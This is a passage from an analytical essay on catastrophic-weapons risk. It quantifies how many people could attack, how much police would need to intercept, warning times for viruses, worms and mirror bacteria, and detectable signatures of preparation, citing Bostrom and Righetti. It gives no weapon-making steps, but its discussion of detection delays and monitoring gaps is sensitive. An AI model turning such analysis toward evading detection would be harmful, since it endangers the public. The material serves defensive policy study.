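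The anthrax letters are not evidence that an insider could have killed millions. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so the harm was mostly limited to people exposed through the mail. The sender may not have wanted many deaths either, since some of the letters included advice to take penicillin.

### Who becomes able first, and how far vetting helps

Some writers worry most about novices, because there are so many of them. Others expect near-experts to become dangerous first, since they lack only a step or two. Both can be right at different times. Imagine a novice who has a one-in-ten chance of completing each of six steps, and a biologist who has mastered four of them and has the same chance at each of the other two. If a new aid raises every one-in-ten chance to one in two, the biologist's chance of overall success rises from one in 100 to one in four, and the novice's from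 one in a million to one in 64.

Righetti counts more than a hundred science graduates for each doctorate in laboratory biology. If there were a hundred novices for every biologist, biologists would account for 99 per cent of expected successes before the new aid and about 14 per cent after it. Trials of AI help in laboratories offer evidence of how soon that shift might happen. It could happen quickly, because each percentage-point rise in science graduates' success rate would add 200,000 capable people, more than the total number of laboratory doctorates.

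Bostrom thinks a new weapon might at first require special equipment and expertise, so "a period of several years" could pass before an average person could master it. During that time, he argues, screening applicants for the relevant laboratory jobs could noticeably reduce the risk, and governments could use the delay to prepare more lasting measures. Employers can vet thirty thousand people who work in known buildings under their own names without anyone watching the rest of the population.

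Limiting how many people are able to attack does more than making people in general less murderous. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people worldwide who would willingly devastate civilization (the "apocalyptic residual") would cut the risk from Type-1 weapons, those that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows, to within several powers of ten, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with such a weapon, and halving the number available changes it by less than a third of one power of ten.

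Even in the early years, vetting would miss some people. If Ivins was the sender, whatever screening his restricted military laboratory used had not stopped him. Checks on new staff also miss people who change after they are hired, and people with the training who have left the profession. Laboratory checks would miss anybody who could do the work at home. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists the idea that amateur biology offers bioterrorists the tools they need among the field's "myths", but it also quotes the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, who predicted that commercial kits would make the methods easier for amateurs to acquire.

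Vetting stops being useful once an attack no longer requires specialist skill, because the people able to attack are no longer concentrated in any workplace or profession. By Righetti's count, about 220 million people worldwide have enough money for an attack. Governments would together have to check all of them, and most have never applied for a laboratory job.

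## How the scale of a single use sets how many attacks must be stopped

How good a government's police would have to be depends on how many people could carry out an attack, how many of them would try, how often an attempt works, and how many successes the society could survive.

### Counting the attacks that get through

The expected number of successful attacks in a year, *E*, is

*E* = *N* × *p* × *s* × (1 − *c*)

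*N* is the number of empowered actors, the people able to carry out the attack. A share *p* of them try in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt works if nobody stops it. The interception rate, *c*, is the share of attempts that police stop before they take effect, so they miss a share 1 − *c*.

Suppose one billion people could make a weapon, one in a million of them tries each year, and half of the attempts would work. Without police there would be 1,000 attempts and 500 successes a year. To bring the successes below one a year, police would have to miss fewer than one attempt in 500, an interception rate above 99.8 per cent. (How many innocent people they would stop along the way is a separate problem.)

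Allowing one success a year is a poor standard if each success destroys a city. When a single success would be intolerable, the relevant measure is the chance of any success in a year. If attacks are independent, that chance is 1 − e⁻ᴱ, which is almost the same as *E* when *E* is small. Keeping the yearly risk under 1 per cent therefore requires an *E* of about 0.01. At 1,000 attempts a year, *c* would have to reach 99.998 per cent, which means police could miss only one attempt every fifty years on average.

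If only 10,000 people can make the weapon, then with the same *p* and *s* and no policing, the risk is about 0.5 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over a century. Under these assumptions, a society could fairly safely go without policing for the few years in which Bostrom expects a new weapon to need specialist skill, but not indefinitely.

The easiest mistake in using the formula is to count the effect of policing twice. The risk chain in *Who Should We Fear More* and records of past plots are both ways to estimate *s*, but police were already at work when those plots failed. Righetti's model of biological attacks multiplies the same kinds of factor and includes the risk of detection in an attacker's chance of success. Anyone who used that figure for *s* and then multiplied by 1 − *c* would count the same arrests twice.

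Attacks on American presidents give some idea of how hard it would be to stop 99.8 per cent of attacks. From a public list, Righetti counts 32 plots to assassinate a president since the Second World War, of which two injured the target. Even if the other thirty all failed because of the police and not the plotters' incompetence, the police would have stopped 94 per cent while guarding one man at a time.

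### Harm that adds up and harm that spreads

The trade-off Bostrom describes between ease and destructiveness affects the interception rate required. Reaching his threshold for devastation, about 1.2 billion deaths, takes 1,200 successful attacks with a weapon that kills a million people at a time, but only two with one that kills a billion. The table keeps the example's 500 successful attacks a year without policing and shows the interception rate that would hold the expected toll over ten years to 1.2 billion.

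| Deaths per success | Successes that add up to 1.2 billion deaths | Interception rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 | none |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 76 per cent |
| 10 million | 120 | 97.6 per cent |
| 100 million | 12 | 99.76 per cent |
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 99.976 per cent |

Each tenfold rise in deaths per attack cuts the share of attempts that police can miss by a factor of ten. Bostrom's threshold, in the first row, is high because 500 successful attacks a year at 100,000 deaths each would kill 50 million people, nearly as many as now die each year from all causes.

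The last rows understate the share of attacks police would have to stop, because they rely on averages. If the expected number of successful attacks is 1,200, the actual number will almost always fall within about a hundred of it. If the expected number is 1.2, there is roughly a one-in-three chance of two or more. A government facing the larger weapon would therefore need a wide margin above the rate in the table.

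Hundreds of separate attackers can cause as much destruction as one doomsday device because, in a large enough population, their total number is close to certain, although nobody can say who they will be. One person who wanted to destroy hundreds of cities would have to build hundreds of bombs and move them into place without getting caught, which Bostrom thinks would be very difficult even if each bomb were fairly easy to make. A conspiracy of hundreds would probably leak. Hundreds of strangers who each act once avoid both problems, and arresting one of them gives the police no lead to the others.

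The reasoning so far treats harm as bounded, meaning that each use, like a bomb, does a limited amount and the uses add up. A contagious virus multiplies in its victims, so the harm from one release depends mostly on what happens afterwards and very little on how much the attacker made. Righetti therefore adds to the model the chance that a release starts an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people, estimated at 20 per cent, and the average number of deaths if it does, estimated at 2.5 million. Rare, enormous epidemics account for much of any such average. Most of the estimates that Righetti compares lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

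Police cannot know beforehand which release will cause enormous harm, so they would have to treat every attempt as if it could. But self-spreading harm takes time, which gives doctors a chance to respond. A second release of the same virus would also reach many people who had already recovered from the first, whereas a second bomb in a second city would do as much damage as the first.

### Why halving the number of attackers barely helps

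Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent depends on a log-uniform assumption about how many people the weapon could kill. He thinks a discovery that lets an average person kill at least a million people is roughly as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody.

On his threshold for devastation, the number of successes needed then runs from 1,200 down to one, a range of about 3.1 powers of ten. If 1,200 people would succeed without interference, even the weakest version of the weapon would be devastating. Halving them to 600 makes a difference only if the weapon needs between 601 and 1,200 uses to cause devastation. Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is about 10 per cent of the range. If the range covered six powers of ten, the same cut would be 5 per cent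 of it.

Stopping half of all attempts has the same effect on *E* as halving *p*, so the same arithmetic applies to policing. In this example, police who intercept half of the attackers leave 90 per cent of the risk in place. Intercepting 90 per cent leaves about 68 per cent, and intercepting 99 per cent leaves 35 per cent. The risk falls to about 3 per cent only if police intercept 99.9 per cent of attackers. Bostrom's reason for not relying on changes in people's motives therefore applies equally to ordinary police work.

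The estimate holds only when there are many attackers to begin with. If four people would succeed, stopping two of them cuts the risk in half. When the expected number of successes is well below one, as with the weapon that 10,000 people can make, halving *p* also halves the yearly risk. So Bostrom's figure of 5 or 10 per cent is consistent with his advice to screen laboratory staff in the early years of a new weapon, when few people can use it.

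The log-uniform assumption reflects a lack of knowledge and isn't based on data. One could reasonably expect very destructive weapons to be rarer than moderately destructive ones. If each tenfold step in destructiveness were half as likely as the one before, halving the 1,200 attackers would cut the risk by only about a fifth, though that is more than under the log-uniform assumption.

### How many people would try

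The least well-supported number in the example is *p*. It comes from Bostrom's guess about the size of the apocalyptic residual, for which he offers no data. His guess is about how many people are willing at a given moment, whereas *p* is the yearly rate of attempts. Among a billion able people, one in a million is 1,000. If all 1,000 acted in the first year, only newly willing people could make attempts after that. There would be about 100 such attempts a year if willingness typically lasted ten years. A constant *p* of one in a million is therefore a pessimistic reading of his figure.

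Records of killings give some idea of the scale. The first rate below comes from *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety*, an article on suicidal pilots, and Righetti calculated the others.

| Act | Population | People or events per million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide followed by suicide | Switzerland, 2001 | 1 |
| Murder-suicide by crashing an airliner | commercial pilots, 1970–2024 | 0.3 |
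| Mass shooting | American adults, 1976–2018 | 0.08 |
| Mass shooting in public | American adults, 1976–2018 | 0.015 |
| Seeking a biological agent as a weapon | people with degrees, 1993–2024 | 0.01 |
| Plotting to kill the president | American adults since 1945 | 0.0025 |

The Swiss figure happens to equal the *p* in the example. But people who kill others and then themselves mostly kill relatives or close acquaintances, and rarely strangers. For *p* to be one in a million, trying to kill a city would have to be as common as these murder-suicides.

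Airline pilots are the most useful comparison because they already have the means to kill a hundred or more strangers within minutes, and no penalty deters somebody who expects to die. Righetti counts six murder-suicides in 54 years among roughly 333,000 pilots. There were fewer pilots in the 1970s, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher. The count is also uncertain because some cases are only suspected. Ynetnews' *From MH370 to Germanwings* (2026) covers crashes that investigators concluded a pilot intended, as well as those where they strongly suspected it.

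Motives for an attack can vary, and some are personal. On 26 June 2026 a light aircraft hit Beijing's tallest building. The authorities concluded that the pilot had crashed on purpose (Pak, 2026, *Beijing authorities determine a pilot deliberately crashed a small plane*) and had been having suicidal thoughts (Aviation Week, 2026, *Light Aircraft's Beijing Skyscraper Crash Blamed On 'Personal Reasons'*).

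Officials in the United Arab Emirates said that a Flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with an emergency axe on 30 September, on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. The captain opened the cockpit door, passengers and crew overpowered the attacker, and two other pilots on board landed the plane in Saudi Arabia. Israeli investigators provisionally believe he acted alone, according to Xinhua's *Flydubai attacker acted alone, preliminary Israeli probe finds* (2026). Lonsdorf's *FlyDubai attacker intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport, investigation finds* (2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation, who said the co-pilot meant to hit Ben Gurion airport. Despairing people and people with a target both add to *p*, and screening designed to find one group could easily miss the other.

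Very few people who think about death go on to kill strangers. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of research on depression among airline pilots, cites a survey in which 4.1 per cent of pilots had recently thought of harming themselves or that they would be better off dead. If that held for all 333,000 pilots, nearly 14,000 would have such thoughts at any one time, yet a pilot commits murder-suicide only about once every nine years. Surveys of dark thoughts or extreme beliefs are therefore a poor basis for estimating *p* unless we also know what fraction of people act on them.

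Righetti's estimates for a biological attack run from 0.3 per million a year for biologists with doctorates down to 0.01 per million for people without a science degree, and the uncertainty range around each spans a factor of about a hundred. The average of two methods in an appendix to the same report is one person in a billion, which is a tenth to a thirtieth of the rates the main model uses for people without such doctorates.

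Estimates like these may be too low, partly because police do not publish every plot they stop. Public records show about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. The estimates also count only people who would put in at least a month of work, and an easier weapon would attract more. If Righetti's rule that half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of effort held for attacks that take only hours, forty times as many people would spend four hours on an attack as would spend a 160-hour month. Nobody has tested the rule over that range, but it would raise an estimate of 0.01 per million to 0.4, close to the rate for airline pilots.

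Fewer people seem willing to kill as the death toll rises. Americans commit between 50 and 80 homicides per million people each year, thousands of times the rate of public mass shootings, though many of the killers could have obtained the guns mass shooters use. In the seven years covered by *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident*, nine American pilots killed themselves by crashing, and only one passenger died with them.

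Righetti collects possible explanations. Most terrorists want attention for a cause more than they want as many deaths as possible, and an infectious weapon may kill their own side. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Lone attackers may be less reluctant to use an infectious weapon, since they have fewer people they regard as their own. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes the goals of killing much of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off a worldwide war and causing human extinction, and many dangerous people hold only one of them. Someone who wants industrial society to collapse, for example, might refuse to use a weapon that would kill everyone.

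Expected deaths depend on how fast people's willingness to use a weapon falls as it gets deadlier. If a weapon is ten times as deadly and more than a tenth as many people would use it, expected deaths still rise. The people in these records killed a few victims, or at most a few hundred, so any estimate of how many people would kill a million is an extrapolation.

The formula also omits groups if *N* counts only individuals. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who worked on the risk chain, as objecting that the fixation on lone attackers leaves terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined". Groups need a separate calculation with a much smaller *N* and a much higher *s*, and the total is the sum of the two results.

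### Attacks that come in waves

Calculating a yearly risk from an expected number of attacks assumed that attackers act independently, but they may not. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* reports that the risk of suicide by crashing in American private aviation was 3.68 times as high in the year after 11 September 2001 as before, and was back to about normal by the third year. The first-year figure is based on four cases. The evidence on the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot flew an airliner into the French Alps, is weaker still. The *Copycats* paper compares three suicides among 454 fatal American accidents in the two years after the crash with six among 1,292 in the five years before. The earlier rate would have produced about two suicides among the 454 accidents, and a difference of one case is too small to show whether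 the crash led to imitation.

Terrorism has had clearer waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that individuals with no link to a group carried out half of these attacks. But the Covid-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or ISIS. Bostrom expects imitation after a first nuclear attack by a private person, because everyone would then have the idea.

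If successes are bunched in groups of four but their average number stays the same, the chance of at least one in a century falls from about 40 per cent to about 12 per cent for the weapon that 10,000 people can make, but any success then brings three more with it. Bunching is therefore an improvement if one success would destroy the society, and worse if the society could recover from one but not from four. Imitation adds attacks that would not otherwise have happened. If *p* rose by a factor of 3.68 in the billion-person example, the police would have to intercept 99.95 per cent of attacks instead of 99.8 per cent to hold successes below one a year, while already dealing with a catastrophe.

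### If the estimate of *p* is a hundred times too high

The table keeps *s* at one half and lowers *p* from one in a million to one in a hundred million.

| Attempts per million able people a year | Successes a year with one billion able, no policing | Interception rate for under one success a year | Interception rate for a yearly risk under 1 per cent | Risk over a century with 10,000 able, no policing |
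|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 99.8 per cent | 99.998 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 0.1 | 50 | 98 per cent | 99.98 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 0.01 | 5 | 80 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

If a billion people could use the weapon and one success would be intolerable, the error hardly matters. Police would still have to stop 99.8 per cent of attempts, while the protection of American presidents can be credited with stopping at most 94 per cent. Even at the one-in-a-billion rate from Righetti's appendix, police would have to stop 98 per cent.

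An error in estimating the share of people willing to attack matters a great deal if the society could bear an occasional success, because a good police force might conceivably stop 80 per cent of attacks. It matters most when only 10,000 people are able to attack, because it then determines whether the weapon is a serious danger or a remote one. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred can therefore agree about a weapon that anyone could use to kill a billion people, but disagree completely about one that requires a doctorate.

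## Warning time before harm becomes irreversible

In the formula for successful attacks, every working attack that police miss counts as a full disaster. That is about right for a bomb, which does its damage at once. A contagious virus needs weeks to reach most of its victims, during which doctors may still save people. How good the police have to be therefore depends partly on how long the harm takes and on two earlier intervals.

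Diffusion time runs from the publication of a method to the point when large numbers of people can use it. Preparation time runs from an attacker's decision to the attack. Warning time runs from the release or launch to the point after which nobody can avert the main harm.

Each interval gives different people a chance to act. While a method is still spreading, engineers can write patches, scientists can develop vaccines, and governments can restrict materials or pass new laws. While an attacker is preparing, police can make an arrest. After the release, only rescue, treatment and containment remain. One interval can be long even if another is short. For example, a man with a rifle might plan for months and kill within a second.

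Warning time helps only if somebody notices the attack and can do something about it soon enough:

useful warning = warning time − delay in detection − time needed to respond

Suppose a gas causes permanent injury 40 minutes after people breathe it. If hospital staff recognize the symptoms after 15 minutes and the antidote takes another 20 to arrive, they have five minutes to spare. If they take 25 minutes to recognize the symptoms, it arrives five minutes too late.

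### How weapons compare

Warning time varies most among weapons that spread by themselves. Slammer was a computer worm that copied itself between machines running Microsoft's database software in January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. A gene drive, an engineered genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, takes many generations to spread through a wild species. The biologist Kevin Esvelt compares gene drives with the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Mirror bacteria might also spread slowly, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study, that containment and defense might become impossible as soon as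 the first experiment succeeds.

| Weapon | Warning time | What could still help after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm or explosive | Seconds at most | Only protection already in place |
| Chemical agent | Minutes to hours | Evacuation, antidotes |
| Ballistic missile | About half an hour between continents, less from nearby | Shelter, interception |
| Fast computer worm | Minutes; Moore and colleagues found that Slammer infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten | Automatic filtering |
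| Contagious respiratory virus | Weeks to months; GCSP gives over 26 per cent of the population in 100 days for Omicron | Isolation, masks, a vaccine if it comes soon enough |
| Gene drive | Months to years | A second drive that overwrites the first |
| Mirror bacteria | Perhaps none after an escape, even if the damage took years | Nothing that experts expect to work |

A half-hour warning of a missile attack is long enough to alert a president but too short to evacuate a city. During the Cold War, such a warning mainly served to make retaliation possible. Bostrom imagines a version of that period in which missile launches were very hard to detect, so neither side could have relied on launching its own missiles in time. That would have made a surprise attack more tempting to a government. But even with reliable warning, the threat of retaliation would not deter the apocalyptic residual, the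 people who would destroy civilization despite a high cost to themselves.

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, just after midnight in New York. It reached its full speed in about three minutes and slowed down only because parts of the network had no capacity left. The Code Red worm of 2001 took 37 minutes to double. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, concludes that "human response was ineffective". A technician who responded within fifteen minutes would have been too late to stop the infection, although engineers brought the worm under control within hours. Slammer carried no destructive code and did its damage by overloading networks and disabling database servers. A worm that erased the data on the machines it infected could have done irreversible harm within ten minutes.

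There had nevertheless been plenty of time to prevent it. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw six months earlier, and machines with the patch were safe, but many owners did not install it during those months.

### An epidemic that doubles every three days

Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infected people and cases double every three days. Cases reach 10,000 after 6.6 doublings, or about 20 days. They reach 80 million, 1 per cent of the world's population, after 13 more doublings, or about 39 more days.

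A doubling time of three days is fast but has a precedent. Omicron infected over a quarter of the population in 100 days, which requires infections to double every three to four days on average if they start from one person. Real epidemics slow down as people recover with some immunity or stay at home, which the example leaves out.

If we call the outbreak uncontrollable at 80 million cases, the warning time is about 59 days. If doctors noticed it at 10,000 cases, 20 of those days would already have passed, leaving 39. A response that took ten days would be finished 29 days before the outbreak became uncontrollable, while one that took 100 days would be finished 61 days after.

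Detecting an outbreak at half as many cases gains only three days. Detecting it at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gains 20 days, which is not enough for a response that needs 100. But it also means there are a hundred times fewer cases to deal with. Esvelt wants health services to be able to make 100,000 rapid tests and 100,000 doses of a trial vaccine within ten days of detecting an epidemic, and to offer the doses to the contacts of known patients. Cases would multiply tenfold in those ten days. An outbreak detected at 100 cases would reach about 1,000, leaving 100 doses for each case, while one detected at 10,000 would reach about 100,000, leaving one dose for each.

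How early doctors could notice depends on the disease and on whom they test. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived an approximation for the average number of cases at detection:

*C* ≈ *d* × *R*₀*ᵍ* / *p*

Here *d* is the number of patients a monitoring system must pick up before it raises the alarm, and *p* is the share of infected people it picks up. *R*₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak, and *g* is the delay between a person's infection and detection, counted in generations of infection. If the alarm needs three patients, hospitals see 5 per cent of the infected, each case infects three others and the delay is two generations, the outbreak has 540 cases when the alarm sounds. Testing twice as large a share would cut that to 270. One more generation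 of delay would raise it to 1,620. (This *p* has nothing to do with the share of people who attempt attacks.)

Better monitoring could have gained only a little time against Covid-19. Liu and colleagues estimate that routine testing of severely ill hospital patients in Wuhan would have found the virus roughly three days sooner, at about 2,300 cases instead of 3,400, and that sampling the city's sewage would have found it later than doctors did. Hospital monitoring might have detected HIV, which people can carry for years without symptoms, up to 110 weeks sooner. Liu and colleagues add that early detection helps only when a coordinated response follows.

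### Vaccines as they stand in 2026

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in May 2026 over an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine existed. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), a briefing by the coalition that funds much of the world's epidemic vaccine research, reports that the Serum Institute of India made trial doses in two weeks once it had the essential materials, and that the first volunteer received a dose within 12 weeks. Detection was also faster, with the first report reaching the World Health Organization less than two weeks after the first case, compared with about a month for Covid-19 and three months for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16.

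A vaccine is still far from ready for doctors to use when the first volunteer receives a dose. According to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), researchers did not begin testing whether a vaccine made for this virus prevents the disease until 30 November, 197 days after the declaration. By then, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

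The Bundibugyo virus spread slowly compared with the example. Cases grew from one to 12,100 over more than 197 days, which is between 13 and 14 doublings, or less than one a fortnight on average. If cases had doubled every three days, one case could have become 268 million in the 12 weeks before the first volunteer received a dose.

Governments and vaccine makers have set a target of producing a safe and effective vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. They have not yet met it, and even 100 days would be too slow for an epidemic that doubles every three days. If doctors recognized the very first patient and did nothing but wait for the vaccine, at that rate the number of cases would pass eight billion on day 99.

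The target makes more sense for slower diseases. With detection at 10,000 cases, a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive before 80 million infections if cases took at least about eight days to double. With detection at 100 cases, it would arrive in time if they took at least about five days. People can also slow a disease down. If school closures and masks stretched the doubling time from three days to eight once the outbreak had reached 10,000 cases, it would need 104 days to reach 80 million, and most of that warning time would come from the response. However, making and giving billions of doses would take months longer, so the slowdown would have to last much more than 100 days.

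Some of the response time is avoidable. CEPI reports that laboratories already had survivors' blood samples and test materials for related viruses, but that problems with transport and cross-border agreements delayed their use. Officials could settle those agreements in advance. Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) announced the fifth yearly review of the 100-day effort and listed persistent weaknesses in early detection during the 2025 outbreaks.

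### Short warning, long warning and no response

A weapon with a short warning time leaves little to do after launch, which favours acting earlier, but the earlier action need not be police work. Patched computers survived the Slammer worm with no warning, and a vaccine given last year or a filter already running in a building protects people in the same way. Short warning makes policing look necessary only when nobody can put such protection in place beforehand.

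A long warning time helps only if people can respond. Gene drives and mirror bacteria might both take years to cause their worst harm, yet experts judge them very differently. Esvelt thinks gene drives favor defense because they are slow, genetic sequencing easily detects them, and a second drive can overwrite the first. When he first thought of building them with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, he was so concerned about whether a defense was possible that he told nobody until he was confident one existed. He and his colleagues published their results only after an experiment had confirmed that overwriting worked.

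Nobody has a comparable answer to mirror bacteria. According to a technical report quoted by Hanks, editor of the news site The Debrief, releasing mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria might reduce their numbers but would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the irreversible harm. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that physicists may be able to help with detection. Even if a good detector cut the delay in detection to almost nothing, it would leave no useful warning, because the time needed to respond has no known limit. A detector could be valuable before a release, for checking what a laboratory was making.

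For mirror bacteria, the useful warning time is the period before anyone creates them. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) estimated that their creation was at least ten years away, though perhaps less with a determined effort. Kalra and colleagues think there may be few reliable signs that somebody is close, so they want governments to act now. They recommend shared research, agreed restraint and verification among the leading scientific countries, above all the United States and China. This approach involves monitoring laboratories and could be enough as long as only a few advanced ones could do the work.

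A disease can also spread unnoticed until the warning time has run out. GCSP's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) distinguishes a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which people are so afraid of a lethal, fast-spreading virus that essential services break down, from a "Stealth" pandemic, in which a virus with a long incubation period infects most of humanity. In the stealth case, years might pass between the release and the first wave of deaths, but the harm would be irreversible once most people carried a virus that doctors could not cure. Rapid vaccines would come too late for people already infected. Only detecting the virus in healthy people, before patients reached hospitals, would give earlier warning, and that would help only if there were a treatment or a way to stop transmission.

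### When there is no time for an arrest

Police, like doctors, lose part of the available time to delays. They have the attacker's preparation time, minus the time before anybody notices and the time it takes to reach the attacker. In the research Righetti cites, arrests came on average a year or more after the first preparations. Police that slow would nearly always be too late to stop an attack with a weapon that took a month to make.

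Bostrom's society of camera-wearers is meant to close that gap. Software would interpret the pictures live and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Suppose that making Bostrom's very easy nuclear weapon takes four hours and looks like ordinary housework until the last 30 minutes. If the officer needs five minutes to decide and a patrol needs 15 to arrive, police have ten minutes to spare. On a farm an hour's drive from the nearest station, they arrive 35 minutes after the bomb is ready. If the whole job took ten minutes, they would be late in the town as well. The officer could still speak to the wearer, but that would not do much to stop somebody who was ready to die.

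People who already hold the means of attack may also need almost no preparation. A pilot alone at the controls only has to decide to attack, and nobody on the ground can intervene. The people who stopped the Flydubai co-pilot in September 2026 were already on the aircraft.

Cameras in every home would not be enough against weapons like these. A government would have to station guards or automatic devices wherever someone might attack, take away the materials, or lock people up before they had done anything, based on unreliable signs that they might. Bostrom discusses such detention as an extreme measure that frightened states might try.

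### Whether the lead time could be hours or days

Bostrom's case for building a surveillance system before it is needed depends on his claim that a weapon could be misused within hours or days of its discovery. He thinks the first disaster could even happen before an agreed response is possible, because people might deny the danger until then or officials might be unable to explain it without teaching others the method. He compares this with nuclear disarmament, where all sides accepted that the danger was real, yet several decades of effort produced only limited cuts.

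In the earlier example, a billion people could use a weapon and 500 a year would succeed without policing. Each month of delay would then mean about 42 successful attacks, and five years spent building a policing system would mean 2,500. If only 10,000 people could use the weapon, the chance of even one successful attack in those five years would be about 2.5 per cent. Whether the state can safely wait therefore depends on how quickly the ability to use the weapon spreads.

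Dangerous methods published so far have mostly spread slowly. Nobody outside a government is known to have built a hydrogen bomb in the decades since *The Progressive* published its article on how the bomb works. Scientists first made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and by Esvelt's account the price of such DNA fell a thousandfold over the next two decades. Yet he judged in 2022 that nothing in the public domain would let an attacker reliably start a new pandemic, even though scientists had by then published their assembly of horsepox, which many people took as a route to smallpox. Attacks have come faster in software, where copying costs nothing. The Slammer worm appeared six months after the patch that revealed the flaw it exploited, and attackers have since become much quicker.

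These cases are a weak test of Bostrom's claim. A hydrogen bomb needs scarce materials and a virus needs laboratory skill, and these requirements kept people from making them after the methods were public. Bostrom has in mind a method that needs neither. The record suggests that such methods are rare, since none has yet appeared outside software, but it cannot show that the next one will spread slowly. Bostrom also allows for a slower case, in which a new weapon stays in expert hands for several years, but he does not estimate how likely either case is.

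A short warning time also makes preventive policing harder. If misuse follows publication within hours, the attacker needed only hours to prepare, so police had only hours to make an arrest. Informants, purchase records and ordinary detective work would be too slow, and only continuous monitoring of nearly everyone, with officers close at hand, would have a chance of preventing the attack. If a weapon takes a year to make, the first attack comes at least a year after publication, even if a million people read the instructions on the first day. A year may be too short to build Bostrom's full system, but it is long enough to begin watching suppliers and to question people who start buying the parts.

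Bostrom calls the danger of keeping a full system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks building one in a panic might be worse, because the government would probably take less care over safeguards than if it had built the system calmly. He suggests designs in which several independent bodies must give permission before anyone can see the data.

The argument for building in advance also assumes that a standby system would stop nearly every attempt as soon as it was switched on. Software that had never watched real households would often mistake cooking for bomb-making, and its operators could learn how often only by running it on real people. Bostrom argues for starting early because the system could not be "made fully reliable overnight", but that is also a reason to doubt that a system left switched off would be reliable on its first day of use.

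## Signs of preparation that can be detected without watching people

Making a weapon can involve buying an unusual chemical, running a large plant or contaminating the soil, and an inspector can notice any of these without knowing who is responsible. These signs are often easier for police to look for than bomb-making itself, which the cameras in Bostrom's surveillance system would have to distinguish from cooking.

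A signature is an observable trace of preparing or carrying out an attack. Its usefulness depends on its strength, which is how easily someone can detect it from a practical distance at an affordable cost, and its distinctiveness, which is how rarely innocent conduct leaves the same trace.

Aum Shinrikyo left physical traces of both its anthrax and its sarin. In 1993 its neighbours in Kameido complained of a foul smell while it was spraying anthrax from the roof. Bad smells in a city have many causes, and although officials took a sample of the liquid, nobody grew anthrax from it until 1999. In 1994 villagers near the cult's rural compound also complained of a smell, and police tested the soil. By November they had found a chemical that sarin leaves behind when it breaks down, which has almost no innocent explanation. This gave them strong evidence of nerve gas four months before the attack.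 A newspaper reported the finding on New Year's Day 1995, but police were still preparing their raid when the cult released sarin in Tokyo on 20 March.

### From sewers to suspects

Some monitoring never touches an individual, and some records everything a person does.

| What somebody monitors | Example | What the monitor learns about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Sequencing of sewage, sensors on unused internet addresses | Almost nothing |
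| Facilities | Inspections of nuclear plants | Who runs the site |
| Materials | Radiation detectors at ports | Who is moving a suspicious load |
| Transactions | Reports of odd chemical purchases, screening of DNA orders | What some customers buy |
| Service logs | Records kept by internet and AI companies | What users ask for and do |
| Known suspects | A phone tap under a warrant | Nearly everything about a few people |
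| Everyone | Bostrom's wearable cameras | Nearly everything about everybody |

Whether a weapon makes preventive policing seem unavoidable depends on how far down the table a government must go to find a trace that is both strong and distinctive.

### Sewage, airports and unused internet addresses

Infected people shed viruses into the sewers, often before they feel ill. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London sewage although no doctor had reported a case of paralysis, and health officials offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine. The scientists knew which virus to look for. To find a new one, a laboratory must sequence all the genetic material in a sample. Nearly all of it comes from harmless microbes, so many people must be infected before the new virus stands out. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' estimate that sewage sampling in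 Wuhan would have found Covid-19 later than doctors did.

Airports allow sampling of travellers from many countries at once. An American programme tests swabs from volunteer passengers and waste water from aircraft. In the winter of 2021–22 it found one branch of the Omicron variant about six weeks before any other American laboratory reported it.

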